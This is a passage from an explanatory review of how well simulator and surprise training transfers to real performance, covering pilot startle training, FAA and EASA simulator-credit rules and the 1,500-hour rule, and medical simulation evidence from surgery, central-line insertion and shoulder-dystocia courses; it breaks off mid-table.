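- **Variable practice** changes the details of a problem between attempts. A pilot who repeats one engine failure can learn to press the left pedal just after takeoff. That habit fails if the other engine stops, so varied practice produces more mistakes. But it also teaches the rule behind the habit, which is to press the pedal on the side of the working engine.
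- **Mixed practice** switches between different problems. The pilot cannot repeat the last answer, and has to recall the right one each time. This is slower than repeating an answer that is still fresh in memory, but a real emergency requires the same kind of recall.
- **Unannounced failures** make the pilot find the fault before responding. The search takes time, and pilots sometimes get it wrong, but they practice a step that an announced drill leaves out.

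Shea and Morgan's experiment with wooden barriers showed the same pattern. If an airline had chosen between the two courses based on how quickly pilots named each fault in practice, it would have picked the predictable course.

The 2018 experiment also suggests that varied practice has limits. Before the main test, all the pilots faced an unrelated problem, an airspeed reading that fell by one knot every second. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to name the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice helped with a new emergency that depended on familiar principles, but the experiment provided no clear evidence that it made pilots better at handling surprise in general. With nine usable times per group, though, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

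### Procedures for any surprise

If practice with particular failures does not prepare pilots for unrelated ones, a procedure that suits any surprise might help. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots four steps with the mnemonic COOL:

- **Calm down:** breathe deeply, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
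- **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings before trying to explain them.
- **Outline:** say what the problem seems to be.
- **Lead:** choose a plan and carry it out.

Twelve other pilots practiced the same emergencies without learning the procedure. Both groups then faced four new ones, including a wing flap that stuck on one side and cargo that broke loose.

The COOL group met 60% of the criteria for good decisions on average, compared with 34% for the control group. For example, more of its pilots allowed extra distance for the final approach when their airspeed readings were unreliable. But both groups were equally good at identifying faults, at 50% each. The procedure seems to have helped pilots make safer plans but not find the cause. That is still useful because a crew cannot always find the cause in time.

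However, the COOL group's immediate flying was worse, meeting 55% of the criteria compared with 78% for the control group. When the cargo shifted and the nose pitched up, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began calling out readings before they had recovered, even though the experimenters had told them to fly the airplane first. The pilots may have been too eager to use the procedure they were there to test. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as its first step. A crew stalling near the ground doesn't have the few seconds to think that a crew at cruising altitude usually has.

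In an earlier trial (*Startle Effect Management*), the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM trained 40 pilots in a similar technique. The pilots became better at gathering information after an unexpected event. But Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task was to carry out the technique properly, not to make the best decisions. The trial showed that airline pilots could use the technique, but not that it led to better decisions.

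A major European airline developed that technique into the "reset" method. A pilot announces a reset, leans back in the seat, breathes slowly, relaxes tense muscles and checks on the other pilot. The crew then rebuilds its understanding of the situation by calling out what it can see. According to Halldale's *First Look*, the airline introduced the method in 2018 with an electronic book, a briefing and a simulator session.

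Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten of the airline's pilots for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024). All were positive about the method, and one described noticing a warning light that the crew had missed. But pilots often left out steps, and they seldom relaxed their muscles. They particularly valued checking on a colleague.

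The pilots also described a strong urge to act at once. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" for the problem that the more stressed pilots are, the more they need the method and the harder it is to start. Checking on the other pilot may partly solve this, since a calm pilot can begin a reset for a startled one.

These interviews are better evidence that pilots like the method than that it makes flights safer. Seven of the ten pilots were instructors, and all ten were judging their own past behavior. Some described being badly affected by a surprise, then said they had not used the method because they "weren't really surprised". Feeling prepared can also be misleading. In *Cabin crew startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 flight attendants and found that training for startle and surprise made them feel better prepared but did not reduce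 the stress or anxiety they reported.

### Whether coping with stress carries over

Stress exposure training teaches people how stress affects them, then has them practice coping as the pressure gradually increases. An instructor cannot reproduce every source of stress, so the training is much more useful if learning to cope with one kind helps people cope with others.

In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) tested this question in a laboratory. People performed a task under stress, received training for that task and source of stress, and then performed the task again. When they later faced a new source of stress or a new task, they kept the benefits of the training.

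This is broader transfer than the pilots showed with the faulty airspeed reading. This may be because staying calm helps in almost any emergency, while knowing how to handle uneven engine power helps in only a few. But transfer between laboratory tasks is a small step compared with transfer from a laboratory to a real emergency.

In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) taught basic flying skills in a simulator to thirty people with no flying experience, some with stress training and some without. Those who had the stress training later flew a real airplane better under stress. The result is valuable because it was measured outside the simulator, but the study tested beginners under stress, not experienced pilots facing surprise.

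### Surprising pilots who expect something to go wrong

Aviation regulators now want pilots to train for surprise, but a simulator session puts pilots on alert. Some of the pilots whom Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed said that the simulator seldom startled or surprised them, because they expected trouble and sometimes knew the scenario in advance. An airline could surprise its pilots by giving them a false program, as Landman's group did, but this probably wouldn't work year after year.

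Someone who knows that something will fail can still be wrong about what it will be. Chen and colleagues explained startle and surprise to their pilots before the flights, yet the pilots' surprise ratings averaged more than 4 out of 5 for the stuck flap, the shifting cargo and a false stall warning. Startle never averaged more than 3.3. A simulator therefore seems better at creating confusion than fear, and airlines can use it to practice several skills that depend on confusion:

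- **Diagnosis:** Instructors can withhold the name of the failure and mix it with others that look similar. The 2018 experiment supports this, though it did not test diagnosis separately from the other changes.
- **Pausing:** Pilots can practice judging when the airplane is safe enough for them to stop and think. The COOL group's mistakes suggest that this timing needs as much practice as the steps themselves.
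- **Changing one's mind:** Instructors can use events in which the obvious explanation is wrong. If a bird strike sets off a false stall warning, the pilot should lower the nose at first, then notice that the speed and the angle of the nose do not fit a stall. None of these experiments tested whether such practice makes pilots quicker to drop a wrong explanation in other emergencies.

Pilots still need rehearsed drills, because when surprised they cannot recall a procedure they have never learned. It probably makes sense to rehearse a response until it is reliable and then present the emergency without warning, but the best time to switch is unknown.

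Researchers have also not proven that training for surprise helps in a real emergency, especially months later. Rogers and colleagues tested students in a real airplane, but even those students knew an upset was coming when they closed their eyes. Researchers cannot safely cause a serious failure in flight without warning the crew, so better evidence may have to come from emergencies that happen anyway. Less serious surprises are common. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a survey of 92 pilots, 95% said they had experienced startle or surprise. Researchers could compare how crews with different training handled such events, although airlines that train differently probably differ in other ways too.

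## How regulators credit simulator hours

A student can be good enough to pass a pilot's test and still lack the flight hours that the law requires, so regulators decide how many of those hours a simulator can replace. They set this credit by rule, and it stays the same until they change it, whereas the saving that researchers measure with a transfer effectiveness ratio varies with the device, the teaching and the number of hours.

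The US instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud, shows the difference. Applicants need 40 hours of instrument time. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, up to 20 of them can usually be in an approved device. Each device hour earns a full hour of credit up to that limit and none beyond it. The flying time saved by each additional device hour probably shrinks gradually, as it seemed to in the Illinois experiment. The last column below uses invented savings for a student who would otherwise need exactly 40 hours of flying.

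| Hours in the device | Flight hours credited | Flight hours really saved |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Next 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Next 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Next 10 | 0 | 1 |

With five hours in the device, this student would be ready after 32.5 hours of flying, but the rule requires 35. With 20 hours in the device, the student could take the test after 20 hours of flying but would need 25.5 to be ready. Too much credit may do little harm, because a thorough flight test should catch students who are not ready. Too little credit makes students pay for flying they do not need to pass the test, though they may learn things in the extra hours that the test does not check.

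### What US rules allow

American rules divide devices into three classes. The FAA (2018) qualifies every full flight simulator and flight training device individually. The third class is cheaper "aviation training devices", rated basic or advanced, and one FAA approval covers every identical unit the manufacturer builds.

The limits below are for airplane pilots. The private pilot limits come from the eCFR's *Aeronautical experience*, and the commercial pilot limits come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeronautical experience* (2025). A "part 142 center" is a training center that the FAA has certified to teach mainly with simulators.

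| Certificate or rating | Hours required | Most hours in a full flight simulator or flight training device | Most hours at a part 142 center | Most hours in an aviation training device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | 40 | 2.5 | 5 | Set in the device's approval letter |
| Instrument rating | 40 (instrument time) | 20 | 30 | 10 if basic, 20 if advanced |
| Commercial pilot | 250 | 50 | 100 | Set in the device's approval letter |
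| Airline transport pilot | 1,500 | 100, in an approved course | 100 | Not included in the 100-hour allowance |

These limits roughly fit the research. The instrument rating allows the most credit, half the required hours, and instrument flying depends least on the outside view, which early trainers could not reproduce. Applicants must still complete three hours of instrument training in an airplane within the two calendar months before the test and make one long flight under instrument rules.

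Outside the part 142 centers, pilots get no more credit toward the instrument rating for time in a full flight simulator than for time in an advanced aviation training device. A new full flight simulator costs $10 million to $25 million, according to Halldale's *The $20 Million Question*. Equal credit is defensible because researchers have found little evidence that training with simulator motion improves flying in real airplanes.

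The limits also change for reasons unrelated to how much people learn. The FAA withdrew approval letters that allowed more credit than the regulations did, according to Redbird's *What the Part 141 Modernization Report Could Mean for Flight Simulators* (2026). It later raised the maximum instrument credit for these devices to 20 hours in *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification* (2016). The credit for the same device therefore fell and then rose within a few years, although its training value had presumably not changed.

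### The 2026 proposals for flight schools

"Part 141" schools teach courses that the FAA has approved in detail, and have their own credit limits. On April 1, 2026, an industry group, the National Flight Training Alliance, sent the FAA 471 pages of recommendations for these schools. One is a new class of "enhanced" device, with a 210-degree outside view and a cockpit laid out like a specific model of airplane. Redbird lists the proposed limits as shares of a course's flight training hours:

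| Device | Private | Instrument | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic aviation training device | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Advanced aviation training device | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Enhanced device (new) | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Training in virtual and mixed reality devices would receive about 10% credit toward a private certificate and 15% toward an instrument rating. The current maximum credit for an instrument course is 40%.

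The evidence Redbird cites supports more use of simulators but not these percentages. In a 2015 study, students in courses that relied heavily on simulators needed about 39% fewer hours in the airplane to earn a private certificate. That figure leaves out their simulator hours and is smaller than the proposed 50%. The other study, which found positive transfer on 33 of 34 tasks, does not show how much flying each simulator hour replaces. Redbird makes simulators and would benefit from higher limits.

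Another proposal would let instructors who are building up the 1,500 hours for an airline certificate log one hour for every two they teach in a flight training device, up to the existing 100-hour limit. Those teaching hours currently do not count toward the total. The argument for the ratio is an analogy with flight engineers, who can already count one hour in three. But an instructor in a simulator mostly watches someone else fly, and the analogy does not show how much watching improves the instructor's own flying.

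None of this is law, and as of August 2026 the FAA had not issued a formal proposal, which would need another round of public comment before a final rule. Halldale's *Part 141 Pilot School Modernization Initiative* (2026) reported an expected wait of 18 to 24 months, while Redbird thinks it will probably take years.

### Europe's capability signatures

The European Union is changing how it describes simulators. Until now, a simulator's type and level have determined what an airline could use it for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* replaces the single level with a "capability signature", which grades 14 features separately. The regulation came into force on April 30, 2026, and most of it applies from April 30, 2028.

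Each feature gets one of four grades: none (N), generic (G), representative (R) or specific (S), which is the highest. The regulation includes a table for converting the old levels. Five of its 14 columns show why one scale was not enough:

| Old category | Cockpit layout | Aircraft systems | Motion | Outside view | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and procedures trainer II | G | G | N | G | R |
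| Flight training device 2 | S | S | N | N | S |
| Full flight simulator, level C | S | S | S | R | S |
| Full flight simulator, level D | S | S | S | S | S |

The flight training device reproduces the cockpit much more exactly than the procedures trainer does, but it has no outside view. Which is better depends on whether the pilot is practicing a checklist or a landing.

An airline can use the signatures to choose a device for each exercise, a method that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls "task-to-tool". In Halldale's *No Level D*, Mark Dransfield, a consultant who worked on the rules, explains that a table gives the minimum grade of each of the 14 features for each training task. Inspecting the cockpit needs no motion and probably no outside view. Harder tasks need more features at higher grades, and the requirements also depend on whether the pilot is still learning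 the task or must reach proficiency.

Task-to-tool is optional and covers only training for a specific aircraft type and airlines' recurrent training. Other European rules will still refer to the old levels, so a device with a signature must at least match the old level's equivalent on every feature. According to EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, the new standards cover touchscreen cockpits and virtual reality for the first time.

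This fits the research on fidelity better than a single scale of levels does, because the realism a trainee needs depends on the task. But the grades describe only how closely a device copies an aircraft, so researchers would still have to measure how much pilots learn from it. If the table requires more realism than a task needs, airlines will keep paying for features that do not help.

Operators outside Europe have a more immediate problem because new European certificates will stop naming a level in 2028. Many simulators in Asia have European certificates, and some national rules there accept a certificate only if it names the simulator as "Level D". Dransfield described an inspector in Singapore who asks for a Level D certificate and is handed a list of 14 grades. He said that a mechanism exists for dealing with this, but that it is unclear how to communicate it to other authorities.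 The conversion table equates Level D with the top grade on every feature, so an inspector can easily check whether a simulator is equivalent, but may still lack the legal power to accept the new certificate.

Asia-Pacific countries have separate aviation authorities, so a training company may need several approvals for one device. Patrick Davis of Acron Aviation, which makes simulators and trains pilots, suggested to Halldale that the authorities copy an existing airline safety audit whose results many countries recognize. The United States still classifies simulators by level.

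### Evidence-based training

Both systems of credit leave open what pilots should practice. Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly for training and checks, which traditionally consisted of a fixed list of maneuvers. Many items on that list dated from early jets, whose engines failed more often. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published an alternative in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (Doc 9995).

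Under this method, analysts collect accident and incident reports, flight recorder data from ordinary flights, observations of crews at work and results from earlier training. They use these to work out which problems matter most for each generation of aircraft and how often pilots should practice handling them. If recorder data showed that crews often continued landings they should have abandoned, an airline could build a scenario in which the approach slowly goes wrong.

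In a typical program, pilots first fly a realistic scenario while an instructor assesses them. They then rehearse maneuvers that need regular repetition, and spend the remaining time on scenarios that develop their weaker skills. Instructors grade competencies such as manual control, communication, decision-making and workload management. After a simulated engine failure, for example, they look at how the crew found the problem, divided the work and chose an airport, as well as how accurately the pilot held the heading. European rules adopted in 2020 let approved airlines use a full program like this in place of the traditional checks.

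The "evidence" in evidence-based training concerns what goes wrong in flight. Researchers can use it to identify problems worth training for, but not to tell whether the training solves them. To test whether the method improves ordinary airline flying, they would need to compare crews trained in the old and new ways, using flight recorder data or observers who did not know how each crew had trained. Such comparisons appear to be rare.

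The Dutch experiment with varied, unannounced failures offers some indirect support, but it did not test this program or measure flying in a real aircraft. Competencies are harder to grade consistently than altitude deviations, so a rise in scores could reflect a change in how instructors grade.

### Who checks the simulators

*Flight Simulators*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA oversaw 1,181 simulators at the end of 2025, up from 190 in 1990. Over the same period, the staff of its simulator program grew from 23 to 25, of whom 14 were inspectors. The number of simulators per staff member therefore rose from about eight to about 47.

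The FAA has coped partly by inspecting simulators less often. Evaluations are normally 12 months apart, but since 2019 the FAA has allowed longer intervals, now up to 36 months, for simulators with good records. Six of the ten simulator operators that GAO interviewed complained of poor communication about these decisions. One had asked for more frequent inspections. FAA officials told GAO that they would not consider such requests, because the longer intervals are meant to reduce the number of evaluations.

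The inspectors also lack experience with many aircraft. Covering every simulator would take about 110 type ratings (qualifications to fly a particular type of aircraft), and the inspectors together hold about 35. Those ratings cover the most common airliners, and operators must supply a pilot who knows the aircraft. The FAA will need new standards for virtual reality and for aircraft that take off like helicopters, and GAO was more concerned about a lack of staff who can write them.

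GAO did not report that the longer intervals had caused poor training. More inspections would not necessarily prevent poor training either, because inspectors mainly check whether the simulator matches the aircraft. Pilots can still learn a harmful lesson in an accurate simulator if the airline designs the exercise badly, as happened with American's wake exercise.

The review left out aviation training devices, for which the part 141 proposals would expand credit. Because the FAA approves these devices by model, a faulty unit may be harder to detect.

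### The 1,500-hour rule

After the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in 2009, Congress required airline first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours. They had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which takes 250. The FAA's final rule, which took effect in 2013, lets military pilots qualify for a restricted certificate with 750 hours and holders of some aviation degrees with 1,000. Graduates with fewer aviation credits need 1,250, according to the text J. J. Keller reproduces.

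Supporters of the rule argue that long experience exposes pilots to bad weather, equipment faults and difficult decisions that instructors cannot schedule in a course. This is plausible, especially since pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong and are hard to surprise. An hours requirement is also easy to verify and hard to meet through coaching. The airlines' record on stalls, which supporters can also cite, began improving in 2009, four years before the rule took effect.

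The best evidence on the other side is the FAA's own analysis of the rule (2013). The FAA estimated that requiring the certificate for first officers would cost $6.4 billion, before savings of $2.3 billion from the reduced-hour routes, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It estimated that the rule's new training requirements, including simulator sessions on stalls and upsets, would bring $577 million in safety benefits at a cost of $313 million. Both Colgan pilots also had more than 1,500 hours.

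Based on these figures, teaching pilots to handle known causes of accidents seems to be a better use of money than adding hours of any kind. The extra hours may still help, since airline accidents are so rare that a real benefit could be too small to identify. The estimated benefits of the training are also forecasts.

The rule also depends on an assumption about transfer, because a light airplane is itself a surrogate for an airliner. The 1,500 hours must include 75 of instrument time, 100 at night and 50 in the relevant class of airplane, which for most airliners is multi-engine. A pilot could log most of the rest teaching beginners in a single-engine airplane in good weather. Those hours count in full, while hours in an airliner simulator stop counting after the first 100. No measured transfer ratio supports valuing the light airplane so much more than the simulator.

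To replace hours with demonstrated competence, regulators would need a test that measures competence well. The instrument checks that Taylor and colleagues studied and the airlines' old stall exercise suggest that existing tests do not always do so.

The reduced-hour routes could provide better evidence. Airlines could use flight-recorder data from first officers' early years of service to compare those who started with 1,000 hours with those who started with 1,500. Researchers would have to account for differences in schooling, because only graduates of approved degree programs can start with 1,000 hours.

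## From simulator scores to patient outcomes in medicine

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that they can seldom show whether one way of training pilots is better than another. Infections and injuries in hospitals are much more common, so medical researchers have a better chance of tracing the effects of practice to real outcomes. They usually distinguish four levels of results: what trainees know, what they can do in a test, how they treat real patients, and what happens to those patients.

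*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies comparing simulator training with no such training. The effects below are in standard deviations. The rows for skill and behavior cover how well trainees worked, not how fast.

| Level | Example of a measure | Studies | Effect, all studies | Effect, randomized trials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
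| Knowledge | Multiple-choice test | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Skill in a test setting | Rating of a simulated operation | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Behavior with patients | Errors in a real procedure | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients | Complications, survival | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Of the 609 studies, 544 (89%) measured only knowledge or skill. Researchers also tested most trainees on the simulator they had practiced on, and only 14% of the skill measures in the table came from a different kind of simulation. The large effect on skill is therefore mostly evidence that people improve in the simulator, not that the improvement transfers to patient care.

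In the randomized trials, the effect on behavior is nearly as large as the effect on skill, but the effect on patients is less than half as large. These effects come from different studies of different procedures, so the table can't show how much any one group's improvement helped its patients. For a complication that either happens or doesn't, the patient effect of 0.37 is equivalent to roughly halving the odds. But Cook and colleagues also counted successful procedures and patients' discomfort as patient effects, so the average does not mean that simulator training halves complications.

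### A test in real gallbladder surgery

Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, ran what they described as the first randomized, blinded test of whether virtual reality (VR) practice improves real surgery. Sixteen surgical residents at Yale had their usual training, and eight of them also practiced on a simulator. The simulator showed geometric shapes rather than organs. The resident held a sphere inside a virtual cube with one instrument and applied a simulated electric hook to it with the other.

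Sessions lasted about an hour. The residents continued until they had matched the average scores of four experienced surgeons, with both hands, on two trials in a row. This took three to eight sessions.

Within two weeks, these residents and the eight without simulator practice each helped remove a patient's gallbladder by keyhole surgery. Two surgeons watched video of one stage, cutting the gallbladder away from the liver, and marked which of eight defined errors occurred in each minute. Neither they nor the supervising surgeons knew who had used the simulator.

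| Result | VR practice | Usual training only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per operation | 1.19 | 7.38 |
| Errors for failing to make progress, per operation | 0.25 | 2.19 |
| Gallbladder injuries, whole group | 1 | 5 |
| Burns to other tissue, whole group | 1 | 5 |
| Takeovers by the supervising surgeon, whole group | 0 | 6 |

The VR group also finished this stage 29% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A longer operation has more minutes in which errors can be scored, but even per minute, the residents with only the usual training made more than four times as many errors.

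This is strong evidence for such a small trial, and it measured operations on patients, unlike the shoulder-surgery study by Lohre and colleagues, which used cadavers. The simulator displayed bare shapes, so the result also fits the finding that cheap medical simulators often teach about as well as costly ones. But the VR group had several extra hours of coaching that explicitly covered avoiding errors, and the trial cannot show whether the same coaching on a simpler device would have worked as well. Seymour and colleagues also defined the errors without linking them to harm, so the result covers behavior with patients but not patient outcomes.

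### Practicing to a standard

Seymour's residents practiced until they reached a set standard, a method called proficiency-based training or mastery learning. Giving everyone five sessions would have ended training too early for some residents and later than necessary for others.

The method's value depends on the quality of its standard, which came from four surgeons at one hospital. Seymour and colleagues wrote that the wider profession would need to check it. Requiring two good trials in a row makes success by luck unlikely, but a trainee could still succeed partly by learning the simulator's quirks.

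Two other randomized trials had good results with similar training:

- Palter and Grantcharov (2014), in *Practice on a VR simulator improves technical performance of surgical novices*, gave novice residents simulator tasks chosen to match their individual proficiency. In real gallbladder operations, their median score for technique was 17.0, compared with 12.5 for residents in conventional training. There were 16 residents in all.
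- A trial by Evans and others concerned central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* summarizes it. The 90 people with mastery training succeeded on the first pass of the needle significantly more often than 95 people who learned in the traditional way.

Neither trial included a group that did the same amount of simulator practice without having to reach a standard, so neither isolates the benefit of the standard. Cook and colleagues tried to isolate it by comparing results across studies. Mastery learning was associated with larger gains in how well trainees performed a task but smaller gains in the quality of the result, though the finding on quality came from only three studies.

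A standard still has a practical advantage because a hospital can require every trainee to meet it before treating a patient. Scheduling hours of practice doesn't ensure that every trainee will reach that level.

### A correlation presented as transfer

*Systematic Review Reveals Virtual Proficiency Predicts Robotic Surgical Success* (Verma, 2026), a review from Swansea University, covers 13 studies with 281 participants, from medical students to expert surgeons. Its main result is a correlation of 0.717 between simulator scores and technical scores in surgery. The pooled correlations came from four cross-sectional studies, which measured people once instead of following them through training.

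A high score can reflect skill gained elsewhere, as with chess players' memory for positions. Including both students and experts also raises the correlation, so 0.717 may overstate how well the simulator distinguishes two residents in the same year.

The review's comparisons of trained and untrained people are better evidence of transfer. In one, novices with simulator training took an average of 20.2 minutes to operate, compared with 30.9 minutes for a control group. Nine of the 13 studies reported that simulation improved technical performance. These results support using the simulators, but they don't show whether patients recover better.

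### Central lines and infections

Central-line training has some of the best evidence of benefits to patients. Bacteria that enter along the line can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. Hospitals count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day.

Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues (2009), in *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, studied 92 residents at a Chicago teaching hospital who completed mastery training on a simulator. In the intensive care unit where they worked, infections fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days. Another unit in the same hospital averaged 5.03 over the whole 32-month study.

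The hospital introduced a package of precautions, including skin disinfectant and full-body drapes, in August 2005, according to Relias Media's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*. Simulator training didn't begin until December 2006, so the start of the package cannot explain the fall, although staff may have gradually become better at following it.

The training later produced a similar result at a community hospital. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*. Residents had to pass a simulated insertion at two sites before working in intensive care. Average scores rose from 36% to 93% at the neck and from 23% to 96% below the collarbone. The unit had 20 infections in 5,235 catheter-days before the training and 6 in 4,670 afterward. After adjusting for how ill the patients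 were, Barsuk and colleagues estimated that the infection rate fell by 74%, with a plausible range of 26% to 91%.

Central lines are a favorable case for this kind of training. Residents did 98% of the insertions at the first hospital, so training them changed nearly every procedure. A lapse in sterile technique can also lead to an infection with few decisions by other people in between.

Neither study was randomized, however, and other changes can reduce these infections too. *Intensivist supervision of resident-placed central venous catheters* reports a decrease after intensive care specialists began supervising residents' insertions. *Sustained reduction of catheter-associated bloodstream infections by simulator-training and self-assessment* (Zingg, Cartier and colleagues, 2011) describes a Geneva program that combined simulator training with a checklist, a ready-made kit, an equipment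 cart and feedback, so it is impossible to tell how much the simulator contributed.

*Performance of medical residents in sterile techniques* describes a randomized trial in which residents either watched a video or watched it and practiced on a simulator. Those who also practiced had better sterile technique, and the training was associated with fewer infections during a later follow-up. Together with the drop in infections at two hospitals, this makes it likely that the simulator training prevented some infections, though it probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

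### Births in which a shoulder is trapped

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvic bone. Pulling hard on the head can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Staff can instead free the shoulder with maneuvers such as bending the mother's legs back toward her abdomen (McRoberts' position).

In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began a one-day emergency course for maternity staff that included 30 minutes of practice for this problem. Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, compared hospital records from the four years before the course with records from 2001 to 2004. Staff had recorded dystocia in 2% of births in both periods, but they handled it very differently:

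- They used McRoberts' position in 87% of cases, up from 29%.
- They used no recognized maneuver in 21 of 262 cases, down from 174 of 324.
- They recorded excessive pulling in 9% of cases, down from 17%.
- Injuries of all kinds to the babies fell from 9.3% of cases to 2.3%.

The training is a more convincing explanation for the fall in injuries because staff also began using the techniques the course had taught, which should prevent this injury.

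*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015) extended the comparison to 2009–2012. Nerve injuries fell from 7.4% of dystocia cases to 2.3%, and then to just over 1%. No baby in the last period had a nerve injury that lasted more than a year. But staff were by then recording dystocia in 3.3% of births, a rate calculated from the birth totals in Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*. If trained staff record milder cases, the injury rate per case will fall even if just as many babies are hurt. Dividing the number of injuries by all eligible births avoids this problem.

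| Period | Eligible births | Dystocia cases | Nerve injuries | Nerve injuries per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999, before training | 15,908 | 324 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 2001–2004 | 13,117 | 262 | 6 | 0.46 |
| 2009–2012 | 17,073 | 562 | 7 | 0.41 |

By this measure, the first drop is just as impressive, and the hospital kept the benefit for a decade. The later improvement nearly disappears.

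Results elsewhere have varied. At a New York hospital, nerve injuries fell from 30% to 11% of dystocia cases after training, and also fell as a share of all vaginal births, according to *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011). An Irish study found no difference, according to the medical news site MDedge.

*Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) reports that neonatal injuries with shoulder dystocia fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries after a Texas hospital introduced training, but the fall was not statistically significant. The hospital had introduced the training because injuries rose in 2023. An unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one, so some of the fall might have happened without the training.

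### The Scottish trial

The Bristol course grew into PROMPT, a package of 14 modules on emergencies during birth. At Southmead, the share of babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth had fallen from 0.86% to 0.44% after training. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

In *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues tested whether PROMPT would work outside hospitals that had adopted it early and enthusiastically. They offered it to 12 maternity units and decided at random when each would start. Each unit sent four staff members to a two-day course, and those four then trained their colleagues. The trial covered 87,204 births.

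The rate of low Apgar scores rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. When the researchers grouped births by the units' assigned start dates and adjusted for the trend over time, the odds of a low score were 21% lower after training, but this difference could have been due to chance. When they used the actual start dates, the odds were almost the same before and after training (odds ratio 1.01).

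If the training had caused the apparent reduction, the reduction should have been clearer when the analysis used the real dates. The trial is therefore good evidence that PROMPT, as these units carried it out, did not noticeably reduce low Apgar scores. It is weaker evidence about the full course, because two units never introduced the course and several left out sessions on monitoring the baby or on shoulder dystocia. The researchers also thought it unlikely that units had trained 90 to 95% of their staff within a year, as successful hospitals had.

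The trial also does not refute the findings on nerve injuries. Many problems can cause a low Apgar score, while the nerve injury is closely tied to how staff handle one emergency, shoulder dystocia. TOSTI, a Dutch randomized trial of a different team training course, found that training halved injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia, though the estimate was compatible with almost no effect. In a model based on that trial, the benefits faded after about three months without refresher training.

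Papageorgiou and colleagues, who use PROMPT at their own hospital in Germany, found improvements in 37 of the 42 studies they reviewed. That count includes studies of knowledge and simulated performance, so it is limited evidence that patients benefited. They also describe a review of 11 randomized trials of emergency training, in which Merriel and others concluded that the training may make little or no difference to patients' survival.

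### Why gains fade before they reach patients

Supervisors prevent many trainee errors from harming anyone. In Seymour's trial, the supervising surgeon took an instrument away from any resident who was struggling and did not respond to advice. This happened six times in the untrained group. If the supervisors then finished the work well, both groups' patients could recover equally well even though one group of residents was much less skilled. The training would still be useful, because residents eventually operate without a supervisor.

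Patients' outcomes also depend on a clinician's teammates. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a study in which 19 teams of six treated a simulated seizure in pregnancy. How quickly a team gave the right drug was unrelated to its members' individual scores for knowledge or manual skill. Training the team may help, but researchers still need to measure its effect on patients. In *Effect of Immersive Virtual Reality Teamwork Training on Safety Behaviors*, Mazur, Butler and colleagues found that ten surgeons who had VR training worked better with their teams in real operations than ten who had not. The surgeons volunteered and were not randomly assigned, and the study did not measure whether patients did better.

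Complication rates also depend on the mix of patients. If a hospital gives its best-trained residents the hardest cases, their patients may have more complications than other residents' patients. Training can prevent only the complications that errors cause. If trainee errors cause 10% of complications, and training removes 80% of those errors, complications will fall by only 8%.

Some outcomes are also hard to interpret. In the Dutch trial, trained teams more often gave large blood transfusions and used surgery or other procedures to stop bleeding. The researchers regarded this as the intended response to training and left severe bleeding out of their combined measure of harm. They may be right, but the measure therefore could not detect a real increase in severe bleeding.

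Other changes made at the same time as simulator training can hide its benefit as well as exaggerate it. For example, if a new checklist reduces complications in both groups of a randomized trial, there are fewer left for the training to prevent.

### What a trial of 20 residents can detect

Even if none of this reduced the benefit, a small trial would usually miss it because serious harms are rare. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20 residents to simulator training or usual training, and the simulator training works as well as it appeared to at the Chicago community hospital. Each resident inserts five central lines, and each line stays in for a week.

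| | Usual training | Simulator training |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10 | 10 |
| Lines inserted | 50 | 50 |
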